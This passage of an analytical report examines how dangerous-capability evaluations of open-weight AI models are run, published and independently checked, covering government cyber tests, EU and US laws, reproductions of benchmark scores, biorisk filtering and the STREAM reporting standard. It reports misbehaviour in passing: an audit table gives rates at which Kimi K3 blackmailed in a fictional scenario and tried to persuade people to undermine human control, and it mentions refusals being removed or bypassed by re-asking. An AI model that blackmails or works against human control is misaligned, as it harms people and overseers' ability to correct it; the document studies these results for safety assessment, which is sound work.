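CAISI has also published results for gpt-oss, but only as a comparison in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Meta and Mistral also used, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Kimi scored 40.0%. On CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi led with 50.5% to 42.2%. These scores, published four months after gpt-oss's release, give readers an independent measure of its ordinary cyber skills. CAISI doesn't report testing a version trained to be harmful, which was the subject of OpenAI's main safety claim.

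#### The British study of the cyber gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, examines how much time defenders have before open models match the abilities of the best closed ones. The institute gave the models 70 tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each task, and identified the closed models that scored about the same as each open one. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier at every difficulty level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

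UK AISI also ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

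CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 is compatible with UK AISI's figure of five months, because CAISI averaged over five subjects while UK AISI looked only at cyber attacks, the subject that matters most for this kind of misuse. A reader who had seen only CAISI's figure might have thought that defenders had more time than they did.

UK AISI says its results probably slightly understate the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Getting past their safeguards took little effort. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. At the developers' listed prices, a full attack run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

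#### A test before the weights came out

Kimi K3 is the only case here in which governments published a test before the developer, Moonshot, released the weights. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

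Without the weights, the institutes could run only some of their tests, which they attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one benchmark, ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They say this makes the estimate less certain than those for other models.

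Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but failed on all 41 tasks to achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best models achieved this on 20 tasks on average. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which makes it look more dangerous than the averages in the same assessment do. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts give a very imprecise estimate of that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms. Readers can weigh this evidence themselves because the institutes published the counts.

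They can also see that GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is 24% in this assessment but 21.4% in the one CAISI dated two weeks earlier, with a margin of about one point. Neither document explains the difference. It could come from a different setup, and it doesn't change the ranking, but OpenAI's and Meta's documents contain similar mismatches.

### What the institutes kept back

CAISI was less open about GLM-5.2's safeguards than about its abilities. It tested whether the model would answer malicious cyber requests, using a private set of 30 that it describes in general terms. In a set that small, each additional answer raises the response rate by more than three percentage points.

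CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions, and found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI describes this test in two sentences. It keeps the questions private and doesn't say how many there were. Leaving out the number is as hard to defend here as it would be in a developer's report.

The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives detailed but useless instructions would look worse on it than one that gives a short, accurate hint. Like Google's violation rate for Gemma 4, the result is evidence of how readily the model answers, not of how capable it is.

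CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals removed, and it acknowledges that its results show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts alone. In this respect, OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss came closer to measuring the real danger than CAISI's published tests of GLM-5.2 did. CAISI may have run more tests in private, since its report covers only what it chose to publish.

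UK AISI has withheld whole evaluations. It reports that open models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, but it doesn't list the models or their scores. The tests may have included gpt-oss, which was released in August 2025.

UK AISI's published work on biology is also hard to apply to a single model. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached AISI's expert baseline for open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. This trend across models makes a developer's claim that its latest model "gives no serious help" harder to accept without evidence, but it can't show that the claim is wrong.

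### What the law requires

Government testing has mostly depended on the company's consent or on the weights already being public. Newer laws require some developers to produce reports, but the laws differ in who gets the full version, what the developer may leave out of the public version, and which models they cover.

#### The EU

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 53 exempts open-source models from this duty. TechCentral.ie points out that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which are subject to all the requirements whatever their licence.

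By default, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must then evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

The exemption also requires an open licence, which under the Commission's guidelines cannot restrict commercial use or charge larger users. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. This suggests that some will have to pay, so the model probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption even if it posed no systemic risk. Muse Glimmer would probably qualify because it has an Apache 2.0 licence.

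Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to give the AI Office an unredacted report on each systemic-risk model, including test results and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can cut anything from it that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

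OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and convince the AI Office in some other way that it does. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, two months before Meta released Muse Spark Open. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office may therefore have seen far more about the model than the public has, but there is no public record of whether it has.

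#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. It does not exempt open-weight models. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

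A developer can cut information from the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it can without undermining the reason for the cut, and keep the full version for five years.

This rule addresses unexplained omissions like those in Meta's account of its Llama 3 uplift study. A company that removed the number of participants from a required document would have to give a reason. But the rule applies to redactions, and the law requires only a summary of the risk assessments, so a developer could leave participant numbers out of the summary and argue that it had redacted nothing.

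Developers also keep the full version of the transparency report and don't routinely send it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office does receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The state's attorney general could seek the full version in an investigation, and can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large companies can afford that, so the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more for its effect on their reputations.

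#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it applied to none of the releases discussed here. The legislature revised it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue and its general approach to redaction. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

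| Law | Who gets the full version | What the public version can leave out | Are open-weight models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office, automatically from signatories and on request from others | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Yes, if they pose systemic risk. Otherwise, models under a genuinely open licence are exempt from most documentation duties |
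| California, SB 53 | Nobody outside the company by default. It must keep the full version for five years | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a description and a reason | Yes, above 10²⁶ calculations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, with a dedicated state office | Much as in California | Yes, above a similar threshold |

#### Would these laws have covered the three main cases?

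Rough arithmetic suggests that the thresholds would exclude most of them. Meta has said that training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision normally used for training. At full speed, that would be:

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

Training runs usually achieve less than half of a chip's full speed, so the real figure is probably about 3 × 10²⁴. (This leaves out any computing that OpenAI used to generate training data, which the EU may count.)

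Estimating the computing used to train Muse Spark Open takes more guesswork because Meta doesn't appear to have published the figure. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and tokens, the pieces of text the model learns from. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would pass the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens and California's after about 400 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Later training by trial and error also counts and could add a lot, so the estimate might be too low.

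| Model | Estimated calculations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes, but providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Probably not | No |
| Muse Spark Open | Unknown, perhaps around 10²⁵ | Possibly | Probably not |

If these estimates are right, OpenAI wasn't legally required to produce its detailed evidence on gpt-oss, and California's rules on redaction may not apply to Muse Spark Open. The thresholds measure how much computing was used to train a model. This is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous the model is, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

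### Can a government check on the public's behalf?

The best argument for confidential government testing is that some questions are too dangerous for anyone else to ask. A specialist with security clearance can compare a model's answer with classified knowledge of how past weapons programmes failed, and can read the rubric that a company rightly withholds from the public. If a government sees all the evidence and can act on it, the public might reasonably accept seeing less of it.

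This argument holds only if the government has both the evidence and the power to act. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and companies take part in its evaluations voluntarily, as Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order intended to give the authorities up to 30 days to examine models before release. The government finalised a voluntary framework for this in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At that point, the public could see neither the rules of the tests nor the results.

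Thirty days may be enough for automated cyber tests, judging by how quickly the two institutes assessed Kimi K3. For slower tests, such as uplift studies, the government would have to rely on the developer's own evidence or do without.

Timing matters more for open-weight models because a government loses most of its power over them on the day of release. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its hosted models on national security grounds, and Engadget reports that Anthropic blocked everyone to make sure it complied. A similar order about Muse Spark Open wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. A government could still fine the developer after release, which may make the next developer more careful.

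The public learns little from even a thorough pre-release test if the result stays secret. Imagine that a government tests 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and can't block any of them. If developers ignore its private warnings, 10% of the released models are still dangerous, so the public learns nothing about a model's safety from knowing that the government tested it. If the warnings persuade developers to hold back five of the dangerous models, 5 of the remaining 95 are dangerous, or about 5%. People are safer, but they still can't tell which five models are dangerous, and the developer of any of those five could truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model.

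Governments also have their own interests. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was "clear that American AI dominates". Readers may wonder whether an agency he oversees would be as quick to publish an alarming result about an American open-weight model. CAISI's reports on Chinese models are easier to trust than Lutnick's summary because they give scores with margins of error, and many of the scores come from public benchmarks that others can rerun. Readers would not be able to check a confidential briefing on Muse Spark Open in this way.

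## What can outsiders test once the weights are public?

Nobody outside a government can rerun its confidential tests, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run their own. How much they can check depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer says the model scored 60.7% on a public coding benchmark, they can run the benchmark themselves. The weights alone aren't enough to check a claim that "experts found no significant uplift", because that result depends on how people performed in a study.

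| What an outsider can do | Example of a claim | Cost and expertise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a public benchmark | "It scored 60.7% on this coding test" | A good programmer, with one graphics processor for a small model or rented servers for a large one | Often the tools, prompts and settings |
| Run a comparable private test | "It is worse than experts at troubleshooting" | Specialists to write and mark the questions, and money to pay them | The developer's questions, rubric and expert baseline |
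| Assess a modified version | "It stays below our threshold even after hostile training" | Tens of dollars to remove refusals, or up to millions to match the attacker OpenAI imagined | The developer's training data and modified weights |
| Run a new uplift study | "It doesn't help novices" | Dozens or hundreds of participants, plus a laboratory for anything beyond planning | The original participants' results |
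| Take the developer's word | "We set the threshold before testing" | None | Any way to check |

### Reproducing a coding score

SWE-bench Verified should be one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat. It has 500 real software problems from twelve Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed each one, so nobody has to interpret a rubric. OpenAI published a score of 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b. But Mavrin writes in *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) that, as far as he knew in March 2026, seven months after the release, nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's scores for that model with tools. OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness (the scaffolding that lets a model use them).

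The benchmark's public leaderboard made OpenAI's figures look doubtful. It listed the larger gpt-oss-120b at 26%, while OpenAI had published 62.4%.

Mavrin found in the leaderboard's logs that the model had called one file-editing tool 860 times, although the harness didn't provide it. The model had apparently learned to rely on that tool in training. To find out which other tools the smaller model would call, Mavrin ran it with no tools defined and recorded its attempts. Asking it directly was unreliable, because it named more than 170 tools of one type, most of them made up. He then supplied the tools it had actually tried to use, and wrote a harness that kept the model's own message format instead of converting it to a more common one.

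| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning setting | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning setting | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

The match is less exact than the 0.3-point difference suggests, since the interval is more than eight points wide. The tests also differed in that OpenAI used a fixed set of 477 tasks, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), whereas Mavrin used all 500. At the high setting, he also retried runs that had overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), which OpenAI may not have done. He knew OpenAI's score in advance, so he may have been tempted to stop adjusting his harness once his result matched.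 Still, three close matches on two benchmarks would be hard to get by luck, and they are good evidence that OpenAI reported the smaller model's scores honestly.

Mavrin blames the same problem for the 36-point gap in the larger model's scores, though he didn't rerun that model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives him some support, reporting that a single harness reproduced or exceeded the official scores of several model families, including gpt-oss.

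In the model card, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as one of its tests for AI self-improvement. Anyone who judged that risk by the leaderboard would have given gpt-oss-120b less than half the score OpenAI obtained. The same mistake in a test of weapons knowledge would make a model look safer than it is.

An outsider who gets the same score as the developer confirms the developer's result. If the outsider's score is higher, the developer probably didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have exaggerated or the outsider may have used the wrong tools.

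Others besides OpenAI leave out such details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) rates the harness description in the original SWE-bench paper "absent", partly because that paper predates most of the software people now use to run the test. The choice of harness can have a large effect on other models' scores too. In a comparison in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older model GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the same 500 problems, depending on which of three harnesses the testers used.

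A flawed benchmark can also produce reproducible scores. Mavrin acknowledges that models may have seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training, which would have inflated both his scores and OpenAI's.

### Separating a model from its filters

An outsider with the weights can also find out how much of a hosted product's caution comes from the model itself. Meta's refusal rates for Muse Spark don't show this, because they cover the whole product. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's model on Moonshot's own servers, with its filter active and reasoning switched on. Agarwal also tested the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning switched off.

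| Result | Moonshot's hosted version | Weights without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario (100 runs) | 4% | 22% to 26%, depending on the grading method |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Agarwal published the audit on 10 August, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. Many of the hosted version's refusals of harmless requests were empty replies, so he attributes them to Moonshot's filter. He can't attribute the other differences to the filter as confidently, because he changed the reasoning setting at the same time. A third test, with reasoning on and no filter, would have helped separate the two effects.

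He also gave Kimi K3 the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The model got 88.9% right, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because the questions are multiple-choice, its score is only weak evidence that Kimi K3 could help someone in a laboratory.

The audit is one person's self-published work, which is a reason for some caution. Agarwal describes all his logs as public, but elsewhere he says the public files don't include Kimi K3's answers to the individual WMDP questions. That would be a serious gap in a report on a hosted model, but it matters less here because anyone who doubts the 88.9% can put the same public questions to the same weights.

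### Building a substitute for a private test

When the developer's questions are private, an outsider has to write new ones, which takes expensive specialists. The BioTIER benchmark, which Meta used on Muse Spark, has only 501 prompts, but *BioTIER* (2026) reports that producing it took a group of anonymous experts and a list of risks developed with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others. Two grant-makers paid for it, and several AI companies contributed to the costs. The paper says the funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.

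Outsiders can also recruit their own experts to supply a missing human baseline. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety did this for the Virology Capabilities Test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 summary of the work, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Once a group has a baseline like this, it can compare every new model against it. SecureBio now publishes all its model scores on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years.

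Rival developers can run such tests too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares Meta's own model with gpt-oss-120b, and some of its biology tests were private. gpt-oss refused 3% to 4% of the questions in two of the tests, so its scores there may be slightly too low. That would make Meta's model look more dangerous by comparison, so it would not favor Meta's claim that its model added little risk.

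The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes biological test results for Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among its twelve comparison models. DeepSeek's own report on V4 lists no safety section, so readers may learn more about the model's biological abilities from a competitor than from DeepSeek. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers behaviour instead. Its developers tested Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 88 safety tasks as their own models, with 16,458 scored answers for each model.

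Rival developers have a stake in the results, however. A developer that wants to show that its release adds little danger benefits if other open models look capable, while one advertising its safety training benefits if they look unsafe. Using the same questions and settings for every model reduces the problem, but the developer still chooses the questions.

A nonprofit has less reason to favour one company. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind leading closed models. But SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. Outsiders can therefore measure an open model's abilities fairly easily but may struggle to tell how far it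 is behind closed models. CAISI avoided this problem because it had versions of the closed models with their filters off.

### Did filtering make Evo 2 safe?

Outsiders have also tested a developer's claim by modifying the model. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The evidence that the model had learned little about these viruses was its poor performance on tests about them.

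*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the protection would hold up against someone who had the weights. The team included researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities. They built BioRiskEval, a set of tests for modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting how harmful a virus is. They ran the tests on the released model and on versions they had trained further, and also tested the information inside the model that doesn't appear in its normal output.

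In some cases, further training quickly and cheaply restored knowledge that the filter was supposed to keep out, but in others recovery was much weaker, even with considerably more training. Some useful information also seems to have been in the released weights already, although it didn't appear in the model's ordinary answers. The researchers could make Evo 2 predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses.

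Evo 2 is still not an effective weapon-design tool. In a post about the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson write that the model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with real measurements at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. The comparison model wasn't much better, so there was less capability for the filter to remove than one might have assumed.

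The study contradicts the safety argument for Evo 2 more than it contradicts any reported result. The developers' low scores were correct for the model as they released it, but they weren't good evidence of what someone with the weights could make the model do. OpenAI tried to address the same problem with malicious fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss.

Wei and colleagues don't conclude that filtering is useless. They tested only one model, and their data on harmfulness came from a few hundred records about a single type of virus. Filtering has worked better in some language models. Casper and colleagues suggest that its effects last longer when developers remove a whole scientific field rather than a narrow topic. But they say precise comparisons are difficult, partly because model cards often omit how much data was filtered out and how much computing power this took.

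Outsiders could test Evo 2 this thoroughly because its developers had stated what they left out, and data on the missing viruses was available in existing scientific databases. For gpt-oss, an outsider would have to train the model on a substitute for OpenAI's internal biology data. If the resulting model still did badly, OpenAI's critics could reasonably blame the substitute data.

### Running a new uplift study

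No outsider can recover the scores from Meta's Llama 3 study, but a university could run a similar one. With 30 two-person teams working six hours each (Meta's real numbers are unknown), participants would spend 360 hours in total, and specialists would then have to mark 30 plans. A laboratory study takes far more participant time. Hong and colleagues' trial would have taken nearly 24,000 hours if everyone had attended every session.

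With open weights, researchers can remove a model's refusals without asking a company to switch off its safeguards, and they can keep exactly the same model for a whole study. Another group could use that model five years later, when a hosted model might no longer exist.

The main difficulty is how long such a study takes. By the time researchers have raised the money, recruited participants and published the results, developers will probably have released several stronger models. A large budget for studying Llama 3 is therefore hard to justify today, even though its original study is still unchecked.

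### Can a different test prove the developer wrong?

OpenAI's and SecureBio's results for o3 can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their specialties. On OpenAI's two tests of fixing laboratory protocols, o3 scored below the human baselines. All three tests measure troubleshooting, but SecureBio's questions are about virology while OpenAI's cover laboratory work more broadly, and the two groups recruited different experts.

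So SecureBio's result weakens any general claim that models like o3 are worse than experts at troubleshooting, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's scores. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss was about level with o3. It is hard to contradict a developer's reported score with a different test, but a single good counterexample could count heavily against the much broader claim that a model "gives no serious help".

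Even after outsiders test a model, people may disagree about what the scores mean. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk as an open question, and more scores from the same kinds of test won't answer it.

Outsiders can also set their own thresholds, but those can't show whether a model crossed the developer's. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. It found none in the red zone, but couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. In August 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China announced that several models had crossed a "key threshold" in Concordia AI's monitoring. Both findings are useful warnings, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have called gpt-oss "High", because OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds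 it registered internally.

Some claims are about how a company ran its evaluation rather than how the model behaves, so outsiders can't check them by testing the weights. For example, OpenAI says it checked its autograder against a biosecurity expert, and Meta says it did a power analysis for the Llama 3 study. To confirm these claims, outsiders would need to see the companies' records.

### Outsiders have to withhold things too

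Independent researchers who find something dangerous must decide, as the developer must, whether to publish the evidence. Wei and colleagues justified publishing partly on the grounds that their data and software were already public and that Evo 2's abilities were still limited. If they had found a reliable way to design a dangerous virus, they would have had good reason to withhold the details, and readers would have had to trust them instead of the developer. Reassuring results are easier to publish in full, so the public record may make open models look somewhat safer than they are.

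Companies' safety systems can also hinder outside testing. Agarwal was auditing Kimi K3, but he used OpenAI's models for comparison and to mark answers. OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use after he had sent it test material, including the WMDP questions. The revocation came after those runs and doesn't seem to have affected his results, but it could discourage other auditors, especially those without a university or company to vouch for them.

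### The answer comes after the release

Mavrin's paper appeared eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, and BioRiskEval came out about eight months after the first paper on Evo 2. Agarwal needed only two weeks, but people could already download Kimi K3 during that time. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary cyber test before Moonshot released the weights, but UK AISI planned to run its usual set of tests only after the release.

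If one of these late checks had found a serious danger, the developer could only have warned people and changed its next model. As one response, Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which developers offer partial access and watch for problems before they publish the weights. That would give outsiders some time beforehand, but they would still need the weights to do everything described here.

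Late results can still affect future releases, because developers often defend a new open model by comparing it with existing ones, as Meta did for Code World Model. If outsiders find that an older model is less capable than its developer reported, the next company will find it harder to argue that its model adds nothing new.

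## How can sensitive evidence be reported so that others can rely on it?

Outside tests of an open model usually come after its release, so anyone judging the danger beforehand depends on the developer's report. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what a report on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Some of them work at METR and SecureBio, which review developers' tests.

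### How STREAM works

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's scores, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum and list the further details needed for full credit. For example, a developer that checked its autograder against human experts meets the minimum by saying so and stating how many experts there were and what qualifications they had. For full credit, it also has to give a figure for how well the autograder and the experts agreed and say whether the check covered all the questions. Full credit is one point, meeting the minimum earns half a point, and anything less earns nothing.

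Every criterion counts equally, so a developer loses as much for not describing its autograder's instructions as for not saying what result would have changed its conclusion. The list of what is missing is therefore more useful than the total score. McCaslin and colleagues don't treat a high total as a pass, because they think a report gives outsiders enough information only if it fully meets every criterion.

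A developer can withhold a hazardous detail without losing points if its report states that it showed that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement about it.

A STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a test of ten easy questions if it described them properly, and for a reckless decision to release the model if it explained its reasoning. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

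### What the first scores found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against version 1 of STREAM, which was still the latest version in October 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write STREAM. The models are all hosted, so the scores don't show how well developers report on open-weight models.

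These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, but they still scored low. No test in Anthropic's report even partly met more than 11 of 23 criteria, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or the combination of results that would have led to a higher risk rating.

Some of the missing details were harmless to publish and would have changed how readers understood the results. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used its own recommended format, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so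 OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the rest. The comparison slightly favors Gemini because the experts took the virology test in its harder format. Still, readers who saw only Google's chart could tell that the model outperformed its predecessors, but not how it compared with experts.

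### OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions

For the long-form biorisk questions, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied. The table below applies the standard to the same test in the gpt-oss model card. It leaves out three criteria on human graders, because a model graded the answers, and three on human baselines, because OpenAI gives no human score in its description of this test. "Cannot tell" means OpenAI may have covered the point in a chart or another part of the card.

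| Criterion | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested and threat model | Cannot tell | Describes the ability and a skilled attacker, but not the type of biological agent |
| Score that would rule the danger in or out | Cannot tell | None given with the test |
| Example question and answer | Not met | None |
| Number of questions | Not met | None |
| Answer format and scoring | Partly met | Long written answers, with no explanation of how points become a score |
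| Origin and checking of the rubric | Partly met | Names Gryphon Scientific and its expertise, but not the authors' qualifications |
| Model used as autograder | Partly met | Names o1-preview, but doesn't describe the changes made to it |
| Marking instructions | Not met | No description |
| Check of the autograder | Partly met | One expert, with no figure for agreement |
| Version tested | Partly met | Separates released from modified models, but labels the variants loosely |
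| Safeguards active | Partly met | Explains how it removed refusals, but not how much effort this took |
| Elicitation methods | Cannot tell | Gives the tools and reasoning setting, but not the prompts |
| Model scores | At least partly met | Charts them, but doesn't give them in the text |
| Margins of error and number of runs | Cannot tell | None in the text |
| Results under other conditions | Partly met | Covers versions with and without harmful fine-tuning |
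| Reason for having no human baseline | Not met | None |
| Alternative comparison | Partly met | Uses other models, without explaining what matching them would mean for risk |
| Conclusion and the evidence behind it | Partly met | Below High, mainly because of the protocol tests, with no weight given to this one |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not met | The thresholds stayed internal |
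| Forecast for the next 12 to 24 months | Cannot tell | None given with the results |
| Time staff had to consider the results | Cannot tell | None given with the results |
| Disagreements | Partly met | Describes urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined |

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 22 criteria and missed five. The other six are unresolved. That looks slightly better than the 8 for o3, but the ratings in the table are informal, whereas Reed and colleagues usually had two people rate each test separately, settled disagreements in meetings, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

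Most of the gaps in the reporting have little to do with hazards. OpenAI could have stated in a few words how many questions there were, and it had published a redacted question in an earlier study of biological threats.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* provides some of the missing details, including the expert score and 95% confidence intervals. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for these because they count only what is in the model report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. This seems harsh on a developer that published a second document, but a single complete account would be better because OpenAI's two accounts of gpt-oss differ.

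The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, puts results from model reports, leaderboards and papers into a common record through its *Evaluation Cards* project. The project treats each empty field as "a claim not made", which makes gaps easy to find in any subject, not only chemistry and biology. But readers can't tell from an empty field whether the developer withheld the detail or never had it, whereas a developer that uses STREAM's exemption for hazards has to say that the detail exists.

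### Advice for uplift studies

STREAM doesn't cover uplift studies, but McCaslin and colleagues include some preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who have run them. They recommend CONSORT and public registries where researchers record their plans in advance. They also describe several problems specific to AI.

Researchers who measure how much AI helps people with a task may struggle to keep it away from the control group. Participants can use a chatbot at home, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate would then be 25%, and the researchers would measure a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 20. They should report how they tried to prevent this and what violations they found.

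People in the AI group often use the model less than researchers expect. They may not know, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. Training helps, but if only the AI group gets it, the training might also teach them some biology. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe any training, the participants' earlier experience with AI, the models and tools they had, and whether safeguards were on. Meta did not report whether safeguards were on in its chemical and biological study of Llama 3.

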